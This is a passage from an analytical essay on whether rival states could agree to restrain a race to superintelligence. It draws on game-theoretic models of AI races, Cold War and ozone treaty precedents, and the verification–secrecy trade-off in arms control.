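In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which a country arms to protect itself, its rival feels threatened and arms in response, and both end up less safe. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI is a hard case because a system that finds weaknesses in a country's own computer networks can also find them in a rival's.

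In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a well-known model of a race to advanced AI, in which competing teams choose how careful to be and being careful slows them down. According to Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the teams are almost level, and adding more teams probably makes restraint harder. Hostility between the teams also matters, because a team that dreads its rival's victory will accept more danger to prevent it.

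One of their surprising results is that knowing more about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that a little less caution might put it in front. This is a reason to doubt that openness always reduces the danger of a race.

Researchers have since built models in which governments decide whether to race at all. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal pace or at an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents misuse, loss of control and war. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a less than even chance, x, of winning.

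Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1 − x, which is worth (1/2 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds the shared harm, c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game with the same two equilibria as the trust dilemma. In an invented example, if winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2 and a cautious country has a 25 percent chance of beating a reckless one, the gain from accelerating is 2, so caution is stable only if c is greater than 2.

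The RAND model supports something weaker than a moratorium, because in it somebody always develops AGI and "restraint" means developing it carefully. It also assumes that both countries have the same information and the same beliefs about the danger, which may not be true of the United States and China.

Roussel and colleagues do model a moratorium. They also let one state be ahead, which matters because the United States leads China. They measure the cost of losing control against the benefit of a safe victory, and find four kinds of strategic situation:

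- Preemption: the cost is too low to outweigh the fear of losing, and both states race.
- Trust: each state will pause if the other does, but not otherwise.
- Safe Harmony: the cost is so high that both pause whatever the other does.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, but the state behind it races in the hope of overtaking.

Their formulas give thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest that have little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. Both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the Trust situation, and above that both pause. If the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Some scepticism about superintelligence could therefore make a moratorium easier to reach, because a government that doubts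 it can win has less reason to gamble.

In this model of subversion, the leader can be cautious because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind has a reason to take risks. This reverses a common assumption about who would break an agreement. American critics of a pause usually worry that the leader would throw away its advantage, but on this model a treaty between unequal powers may need to offer more to the weaker one.

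The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The model's 15 percent risk comes only from the winner's AI. If the race might also cause a war, it would be more dangerous, and restraint would be somewhat easier to justify than the model suggests. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding risks that accumulate over time to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

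### Choosing more than once

Governments choose more than once, so they can watch each other, change course and retaliate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each can adopt a "grim trigger", which means holding back until its rival races and then racing forever. Cheating then brings one good round followed by many bad ones. Game theorists have proved that this threat can sustain cooperation if the players care enough about the future and do not know when the game will end. If they know which round is the last, they will both race in it, since no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

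This is hard to apply to AI because developing AGI may end the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore give each round a probability p of passing without AGI. When p is high, countries expect many more rounds, so the steady benefits of careful development and the threat of losing them both matter a lot. When p is low, a country that cheats may win before anyone can punish it. So repeated play does most to encourage restraint while AGI seems far away, which is also when governments may see the least need for an agreement.

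Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a contest in which two AI developers can change speed at any moment. The developers are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of it. They ask whether the developers would keep racing or pace themselves so that AI does not outpace safety research. At low risk, only racing is stable. In a middle range, both are stable. At high risk, pacing remains stable but permanent racing does not.

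The middle range is their version of a trust dilemma. In one of their examples, a developer with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. This is worthwhile if the rival will then slow down too. But if the rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it races even though the gain is only about 1.5 percent.

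Fudenberg and Koh also model developers who can hide their progress for a fixed time before releasing a product. In most of the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a developer that cheats build a large lead before anyone can respond. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, information can be dangerous because the teams have no agreement to protect, so knowing a rival's position only helps them decide how recklessly to proceed. But once two states have agreed to hold back, each needs to know whether the other is doing so.

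Restraint can be rational even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if cheating might be caught in time. In Gan's example, a state that secretly advances gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out soon enough to restart its own programme, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. A 32 percent chance of timely discovery therefore makes cheating no better than complying, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The threat to restart is credible because the betrayed state would get 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

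But deterrence at that level still leaves a cheat with a 68 percent chance of success. It works only because a would-be cheat weighs the risks, and a government that feared for its survival might want much better odds of stopping one. Deterrence also weakens with time. Gan assumes that both states keep adding computing power during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that broke the agreement could catch up with the paused leader. The follower would need 12 months at the start but less than six after two years. In Gan's example, the two states can sustain their agreement for 18.9 months, or 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on payoffs chosen for illustration, so they are a poor guide to how long a real pause could last. The more important point is that a pause becomes harder to enforce as computing power grows, and limiting that growth would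 slow the process.

### The objection from relative gains

In all these models, both states can be better off at once. Some international relations theorists object that rivals care mostly about their position relative to each other, so the state that gains less may reject an agreement even if it makes both safer.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. A state that pauses while its rival keeps going becomes less secure. Each state therefore invests as little in safety as it can, even though the world would be better off if both invested more. The paper concludes that the AI arms race is a prisoner's dilemma.

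Suppose ψ is 1, the leader has a capability of 10, and its rival has 7. The leader's security is then 3 and the rival's is −3. If each advances by 5, to 15 and 12, their security does not change, but both have run the risk of catastrophe. An agreement that froze the gap would give them the same relative positions without that risk. States that care about relative gains therefore have no reason on that account to prefer a race that nobody expects to change the balance. They do have a reason to cheat, because a state that secretly advanced by 5 while its rival stood still would gain 5 in security. They are also suspicious of any agreement that would change the gap.

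The formula leaves out survival. A destroyed state has no relative position, and the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that a threat to humanity is also a threat to every nation's survival. Katzke and Futerman agree, but point out that a government may think defeat by its rival is the more likely disaster, as the United States does in their 10 and 20 percent example.

The earlier illustration can also include relative gains if the values of winning and losing are changed. If a government cared so much about supremacy that it valued a safe victory at 2 instead of 1.25, the risk from a single racer would have to exceed 50 percent, rather than the original 20 percent, before common restraint became more attractive than racing alone. A sufficiently dangerous technology could still meet that condition.

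Hatred of losing has a different effect. A government might prefer universal catastrophe to a rival's victory, valuing that victory at −0.5 and catastrophe at 0. With risks of 30 and 40 percent, racing alone is still worth 0.875 and common restraint is still worth 1. The government would rationally hold back if it was more than 82 percent confident that its rival would too. So even a government that believes "Better dead than Red" could rationally accept an agreement, unless it doubts that its rival will keep it.

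### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country with the same interests, fearing both a rival's dominance and an out-of-control AI, could instead threaten to wreck any project that might produce either. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the Meta executive who later called for the industry to change course.

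Under MAIM, a state that made a dangerous bid for superintelligence could expect its rivals to respond, first with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical attacks on its data centres. If every state expected this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a stand-off that may soon exist and suggesting how to keep it stable, not calling for attacks on other countries' facilities.

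The threat of sabotage lowers T, the value of racing alone. In the example with risks of 10 and 20 percent, T was 1.125, so each state had reason to race even if the other held back. If a rival could wreck the project half the time, leaving the racing state with 0.8 after its wasted effort, T would fall to about 0.96, below the 1 that each state gets when both hold back. Sabotage would then have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, even without a treaty.

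States have attacked each other's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. It suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage may arise by default. These precedents are only partly reassuring, since in each case the attacker was trying to stop an enemy with few or no nuclear weapons. The United States and China would be threatening each other while both had large nuclear arsenals.

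Stability would also require each side to be able to see what the other was doing and stop it, and states might lose that ability. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage harder, and that developers may learn to protect their projects against cyberattacks. Deterrence would then depend only on threats of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. A government might doubt such a threat, and its rival might feel obliged to prove that it was serious. Better security could also invite a strike because, as Katzke and Futerman note, extreme measures against spies would probably concentrate a project in fewer places, where a single attack could destroy it.

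Deterrence and agreement both require states to know a good deal about each other's AI programmes and to share some idea of which projects are too dangerous. A treaty can define that threshold in writing, whereas under MAIM each government sets its own, so a company training an ordinary commercial model could cross one without knowing it existed.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a third approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. For example, it could make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled forces. A country could begin this work without anyone else's consent, and being less afraid of a rival's success would raise S and make restraint less frightening. However, the strategy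 is better suited to dealing with a hostile army than with a superintelligence that no army could stop.

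## When have rival states acted on a danger they shared?

Nathan Sears studied how governments have responded to dangers they shared. He held that a threat to humanity threatens every nation, and his article *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* concludes that security is now better understood as the survival of humanity. He then had to explain why the great powers seldom act as if they agree.

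### Why great powers fail to act

Sears called the problem "macrosecuritization failure". To securitize an issue is to persuade the people whose support is needed that it threatens the survival of something they value, so that they accept measures they would normally refuse. For example, a government that presents an epidemic as an emergency can close every school, which would cause uproar in an ordinary flu season. In macrosecuritization, the threat is to something larger than one state, possibly all of humanity. Macrosecuritization fails when credible people warn of such a threat and propose a solution, but states do too little to remove the threat.

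In his doctoral dissertation, whose abstract is reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argued that the great powers decide between them whether anyone acts on a shared danger, because no world authority can act for humanity. They may see the technology as a threat to everyone that requires states to restrain themselves together, or they may see a rival state as the threat and try to stay ahead of it. When the second view prevails, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the technology. Sears had already warned in *Existential Security* (2020) that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse.

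He thought three conditions decide which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the domestic influence and interests of the people pressing each account, and what leaders believe about the threat. He compared the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. The conditions differed between the first two cases. In 1946 a world war had just overturned the balance of power, and generals had more say over the bomb than the scientists who wanted to share control of it. By the late 1960s the superpowers were approaching nuclear parity, and the American military was not strongly attached to biological weapons.

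Three cases cannot show which of the theory's three conditions mattered. The theory may also be circular. If the main sign that the national account has prevailed is that states fail to cooperate, then its success cannot explain that failure. The theory also seems to leave little room for governments that cooperate for selfish reasons, as several did in the cases below.

Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may still see defeat as the more likely disaster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) goes further, suggesting that rational leaders might accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Katzke and Futerman quote a contrary view from the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere and thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than any chance of ending mankind.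 But they call this position extreme and don't want an agreement to depend on governments adopting it.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to Sears's remedy because somebody has to decide what counts as a threat to humanity and which emergency measures it justifies. In practice, that will probably be whoever already has power. They fear that governments could use the idea to pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", and they point out that people have committed much violence in the name of humanity and civilisation. Sears had some sympathy with this. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, recounts a 2020 conversation in which Sears asked who defines humanity "and for what ends" and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences.

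Building on Sears, Lewis-Jones (2025) thinks in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* that states will protect humanity only once they see doing so as part of their own national security. This is close to the argument from minimal interests, and it requires much less of governments than a new loyalty to the species would. Five attempts at agreement give some idea of when this kind of self-interest leads states to agree.

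### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, told the other members that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". Nobody there wanted an atomic war, and they all knew what a single bomb had done to Hiroshima.

Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. States that cheated would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only when the system was working.

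The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while America still had a monopoly. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would have known how to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists might not. Moscow instead proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and settle the controls later. Washington would then have given up its weapons with no assurance that Stalin was not building his own, which he was. The United States also hurt its case by testing two more bombs in the Pacific that July.

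At the end of December the commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

Both governments could see the danger, but they failed to reach a deal. Each proposed a sequence of steps that left the other exposed during the transition, when a handful of bombs could have been decisive. Historians still argue about whether either side wanted a deal. If Stalin was determined to have the bomb whatever the Americans offered, no timetable would have satisfied him.

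Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer another explanation and test it on these negotiations and on climate talks between 1987 and 1992. They argue that the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that history will continue indefinitely. Accepting that a weapon could end it means questioning whether sovereign states should control such weapons, so policymakers drift towards treating the danger as one humanity can live with. The Baruch Plan would have required a large surrender of sovereignty, including foreign ownership of mines, whereas the nuclear treaties that rivals later signed required no such surrender.

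### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers considered them unreliable and of little use to a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, while poorer states might find them a cheap way to threaten a superpower. The Soviet Union had the same reason to keep them out of other countries' hands. The two governments seemed to disagree about little, and in 1972 they signed a convention banning the development, production and stockpiling of the weapons.

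It had no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme almost at once. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin did not admit to the programme until 1992.

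Belfield doubts that Sears should have counted the convention as a success, because the Soviets went on to build what he calls "the largest biological weapons programme ever". Sears's case study ends in 1972, so it can help explain why rivals signed, but it doesn't cover whether they complied.

The Biological Weapons Convention had some value, since the American programme had ended and most other countries never started one. But it failed in the way that matters most for a ban on superintelligence, because the Soviet Union, a great power with a large scientific establishment, ran a huge secret programme for almost two decades. Ken Alibek, a senior official in that programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in 1991. If his colleagues thought the same, inspections might have removed one motive for cheating as well as making it harder.

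### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Both had begun to build anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. American officials came to see these systems as a danger. If one side could block most of the other's missiles, the other would build more, and in a crisis the side with the defense might be tempted to strike first and rely on it to stop the missiles that survived.

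When the Americans argued in 1967 that missile defences would fuel the arms race, Soviet Prime Minister Kosygin replied that defences protected people and that the two sides should limit offensive weapons instead. Five years later his government signed a treaty restricting each country to two anti-ballistic missile (ABM) sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 the two countries reduced this to one site. A state's view of its own interest can evidently change during negotiations, though the cost of ABM systems and doubts about whether they would work must have helped.

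A second agreement, from the same Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The two sides' interests conflicted more here, because each wanted to limit whatever the other had most of. The compromise left the Soviet Union with more launchers, while the United States kept its lead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads.

Each side watched the other with satellites rather than allowing inspectors in. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them, and took its complaints to a joint commission. A satellite could photograph a missile silo but could not count the warheads on the missile inside. Partly for that reason, the negotiators limited launchers rather than warheads. Both countries responded by putting more warheads on each missile, and their combined warhead total rose by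 thousands.

The ABM Treaty did better. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, then agreed to dismantle the radar before it became operational. Radars of that size take years to build, so the United States had plenty of time to object and, if necessary, respond. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew under its exit clause to build defences against smaller states.

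Belfield offers the ABM Treaty as an example of great-power cooperation that he would have liked to discuss with Sears. The treaty fits the theory poorly because both governments were thinking about national security in the traditional sense, and each wanted to be sure it could still destroy the other. The agreement made the situation more stable, but Sears could correctly reply that it left humanity under the same threat as before.

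### The INF Treaty and START

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both sides feared such missiles in Europe because they could reach their targets within minutes, and leaders might have to decide whether to retaliate before they knew what was happening. The Soviet Union had the larger arsenal and destroyed 1,846 missiles, while the United States destroyed 846. Moscow also dropped its demand that the treaty include British and French weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce both military spending and tension with the West, accepted terms that his predecessors had rejected.

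Neither side would have considered such checks in 1972. Inspectors visited bases at short notice and watched crews destroy missiles. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for 13 years, while Soviet (later Russian) inspectors did the same outside a plant in Utah. The Americans needed to be at Votkinsk because part of a Soviet missile that remained legal looked like part of a banned one, and they used an X-ray scanner to tell the two parts apart.

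The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, applied similar methods to long-range weapons. New START, which replaced it in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile they chose.

None of these arrangements survived the worsening of political relations. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, an accusation Russia denied. Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. The treaty's limits expired on February 5, 2026, with nothing to replace them.

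Russia had offered to observe the warhead limit for another year if the United States did too. Moscow says it received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which relays the Russian state broadcaster RT. In the arms-control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By October those six months had passed, and Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was calling the lack of any legal framework "extremely dangerous".

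The United States and Russia hold about 87 percent of the world's nuclear weapons, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, but they no longer agree on who should take part in negotiations. Washington wants China in any new agreement, while Moscow wants to take British and French weapons into account. France has said it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

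*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". If the report is right, the three rivals affirmed a common interest in survival while none of them was under any agreed limit on the number of its strategic weapons, which suggests that agreeing about the danger was easier than agreeing to limits.

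### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer was thinning drastically over Antarctica each spring. More ultraviolet light would mean more skin cancer in every country, and no government would gain from that.

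Governments still disagreed about who should pay. European producers resisted deep cuts and suspected that their American competitors already had substitutes ready to sell. Poorer countries wanted cheap refrigerators and had done little to cause the problem. The Soviet Union did not want to abandon factories it was already building.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with these objections one at a time. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Poorer countries got ten extra years, and the Soviet Union got an allowance for its unfinished factories. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to join could lose both suppliers and customers.

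DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and substitutes soon became widely available. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had made clear that they would not join without financial help.

Governments report their own production and trade of CFCs, which might be a weak check on its own, but the gases end up in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action. The world has phased out almost all the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol covers,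 and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success of the five, and the one in which cheating mattered least. A factory that secretly made CFCs could earn its owners some money but not threaten another country's independence, so nobody had to catch it within weeks.

### What separated success from failure

| Case | What the checks could detect | Could a hidden breach have been decisive? | What the more reluctant side received | How long the limits lasted |
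|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Mines, reactors and factories, under international ownership | Possibly, when nobody else had the bomb | A promise that America would disarm later | They never began |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost nothing | Probably not against a nuclear power | Nothing specific | Still in force, but the Soviet Union broke them for almost two decades |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Silos, submarines and large radars | No, both sides had too many weapons | More launchers than its rival | Launcher freeze: five years at first; ABM limits: until 2002 |
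| INF and START | Individual missiles, and warheads on selected missiles | No, for the same reason | Removal of American missiles based near its territory | INF: until 2019; START limits: until 2026, with a break around 2010 |
| Montreal Protocol | Reported production and trade, and gases in the air | No | More time, and money | Still in force |

The superpowers accepted imperfect verification when cheating could not have won a war. In 1946 a few hidden bombs might have decided a war, but by 1972 each side had so many nuclear weapons that a few dozen hidden missiles would have made little difference. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a ban on it would resemble the 1946 negotiations, because a single breach could decide a war. If AI spreads gradually and no single system is decisive, the later treaties are a better guide.

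Successful limits also applied to things each side could already observe, or was willing to let the other observe. That willingness is uncommon, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (summarised by Katzke and Futerman) argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring close enough to prove compliance can also threaten a state's security. A limit that covers only the visible part of an arsenal pushes competition into the rest, as the growth in warheads after 1972 showed.

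How much states had to give up predicted whether they acted better than how strongly they believed in the danger. That belief was probably as strong in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy, as at any later date. The United States later gave up biological weapons that it hardly wanted, and chemical companies gave up CFCs when they had something else to sell. A sceptic could conclude that governments mostly sign promises they would have kept anyway. The INF Treaty is the best counterexample, since the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but it took an unusual leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to agree to that.

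Nixon and Brezhnev had no common ideology and little trust in each other, but both could defend the ABM Treaty at home as good for their own country. The agreement didn't require shared values or concern for humanity as a whole. This supports Lewis-Jones's view that states have to find that humanity's survival is in their own interests. It gives less support to the case for a moratorium, because the two superpowers never agreed to give up the weapons that most endangered them both, only on how many to keep and which kinds.

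### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments ordered the missiles covered by the Cold War treaties, paid for them and decided where they went. Private companies build frontier AI, so a government that signed an agreement would have to make those companies comply. This has some precedent, since the Utah plant where Soviet inspectors worked belonged to a private company and the Montreal Protocol regulated a whole industry. But the company in Utah was making missile parts for the government, whereas an AI company has its own investors and customers and may understand what it has built better than its government does.

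Civilian use is a bigger problem for most of the comparisons. States don't keep ballistic missiles for their commercial value, so the INF Treaty could abolish a whole class of them without hurting the economy. But the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software. The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent, because laboratories that make vaccines can also grow pathogens, and Biopreparat showed how well a weapons programme can hide inside such an industry. CFCs were civilian products too, but they had substitutes. Tegmark's "tool AI" might be a substitute for superintelligence, if it could provide most of the same benefits. But a government that wanted superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals would not accept that substitute.

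Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also harder to count than missiles. Inspectors at Votkinsk knew what a banned missile looked like, but an inspector in a data centre might not be able to tell a banned model from a permitted one, and crushing a chip would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. An agreement could limit computing power instead, as SALT I limited launchers, but developers could then try to get more out of each chip, as the superpowers did with each missile.

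The pace of change in AI makes this worse. The Americans had six years to argue about the radar at Krasnoyarsk, and negotiators took almost three years to turn the first Montreal terms into a complete phase-out. A disagreement that long could easily outlast America's lead of some months in AI, and a limit on training compute might be out of date before enough legislatures had ratified it. The Montreal Protocol partly solves this problem by letting members tighten existing controls without negotiating a new treaty, which they have done repeatedly. But they could rely on scientific panels that broadly agreed about ozone, and there is no comparable agreement about AI yet.

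Finally, AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Hiroshima had shown the world what an atomic bomb could do, and satellite images showed the hole in the ozone layer. The breaches by AI agents in 2026 were real but caused limited harm, so governments that doubt the larger danger can still dismiss it as speculation. But the five cases don't suggest that a disaster would decide whether states reach an agreement. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and the Baruch Plan failed less than 18 months after Hiroshima. In a race to superintelligence, waiting for a disaster might also mean acting too late, because the event that shows people have lost control of an AI could be the one an agreement was supposed to prevent.

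## Could rivals check each other's compliance without exposing their secrets?

A government willing to hold back if its rival does must still be confident enough that the rival is holding back. The rival's promises add little confidence, because a state that planned to cheat would make the same promises. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, warned in 2021 that "so-called mutual interests can be insufficient" for arms control, which also has to balance transparency against secrecy.

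Premise 3 is that each state can check the others' compliance on terms it will accept. Inspections cost money, but exposing secrets is the larger problem. Inspectors who look closely enough to catch a cheat will also see other things, some of which would help their own side in a war.

### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely agree to spend less on their armed forces. Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on them in 2016, and two rivals who agreed to cut spending could keep the same balance of power and both be richer. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, explains too little, since a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side in to look. They therefore ask why states so often refuse to do so.

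Rivals that want to check each other's compliance face a transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that the monitored side becomes easier to attack or outbuild.

In their model, one state could arm and the other watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state does better to keep its word when

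[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where:

- λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds before the other state can react.
- τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, and so the most that the other state could offer as a reward for compliance.
- G is what the first state would gain by arming successfully, compared with the punishment for cheating.
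- k is the cost of the attempt.

The left side is the reward that a cheating state can expect to lose. It loses the reward if the other state catches it, and also if it succeeds, because everyone then knows about the new weapon. With invented values of 10 percent for λ, 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, the watching state needs at least a 33 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If G is 80, it needs 67 percent. Faster progress towards the weapon also makes cheating harder to deter. With G at 50, raising λ to 15 percent raises the necessary chance of detection from 33 to 59 percent.

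Openness also has an upper limit, past which the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If it reached that limit once monitoring could detect half of all attempts, the two states could make a deal over the prize worth 50 but not over the one worth 80.

If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no limit on how much of it states could accept, and Coe and Vaynman show that they could then make a deal however tempting it was to cheat. A state with perfect monitoring would see a breach at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. In their model, arms control would be possible even for a technology that promised a decisive military advantage. But the monitoring would have to be very good, so the monitored side would need to have few secrets near whatever the inspectors looked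 at.

Katzke and Futerman can accept much weaker monitoring because they treat the race as a trust dilemma, whereas Coe and Vaynman assume that rivals are always tempted to cheat.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three sets of negotiations, including the long dispute over Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He had suspended the programmes by 1996, planning to restart them once sanctions ended, but he kept obstructing the inspectors. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also guarded his life, and the palaces where he lived were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether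 agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior Americans took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

Saddam's fear for his own survival therefore helped bring on the war that ended his rule. Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is harder to believe, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found another reason to go to war.

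Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, so the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one without sending inspectors. Nobody could be so confident about aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to military ones. Inspectors could have checked, as the Allies had done in Germany after 1919, but Britain refused to accept them. The Admiralty admitted privately that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Ministers also worried that the French would stop believing Britain's promise to defend them against Germany if they learned how poorly supplied Britain was.

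In these private papers, British ministers were telling each other that inspections would expose secrets, which suggests they believed it. A government could say the same in public simply because it disliked an agreement.

The Cold War evidence is similar. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then decided that it could not accept them itself, and the INF Treaty provided for narrower ones. By then Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The people a government consults can evidently affect how bad the trade-off between verification and secrecy looks to it.

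The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman name three things that could ease the trade-off: a neutral inspector whom both sides trust, better remote sensors, and more open societies. The last is awkward for an American-Chinese agreement. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it wanted inspections, which the more closed Soviet Union resisted.

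### Two tests for a technology

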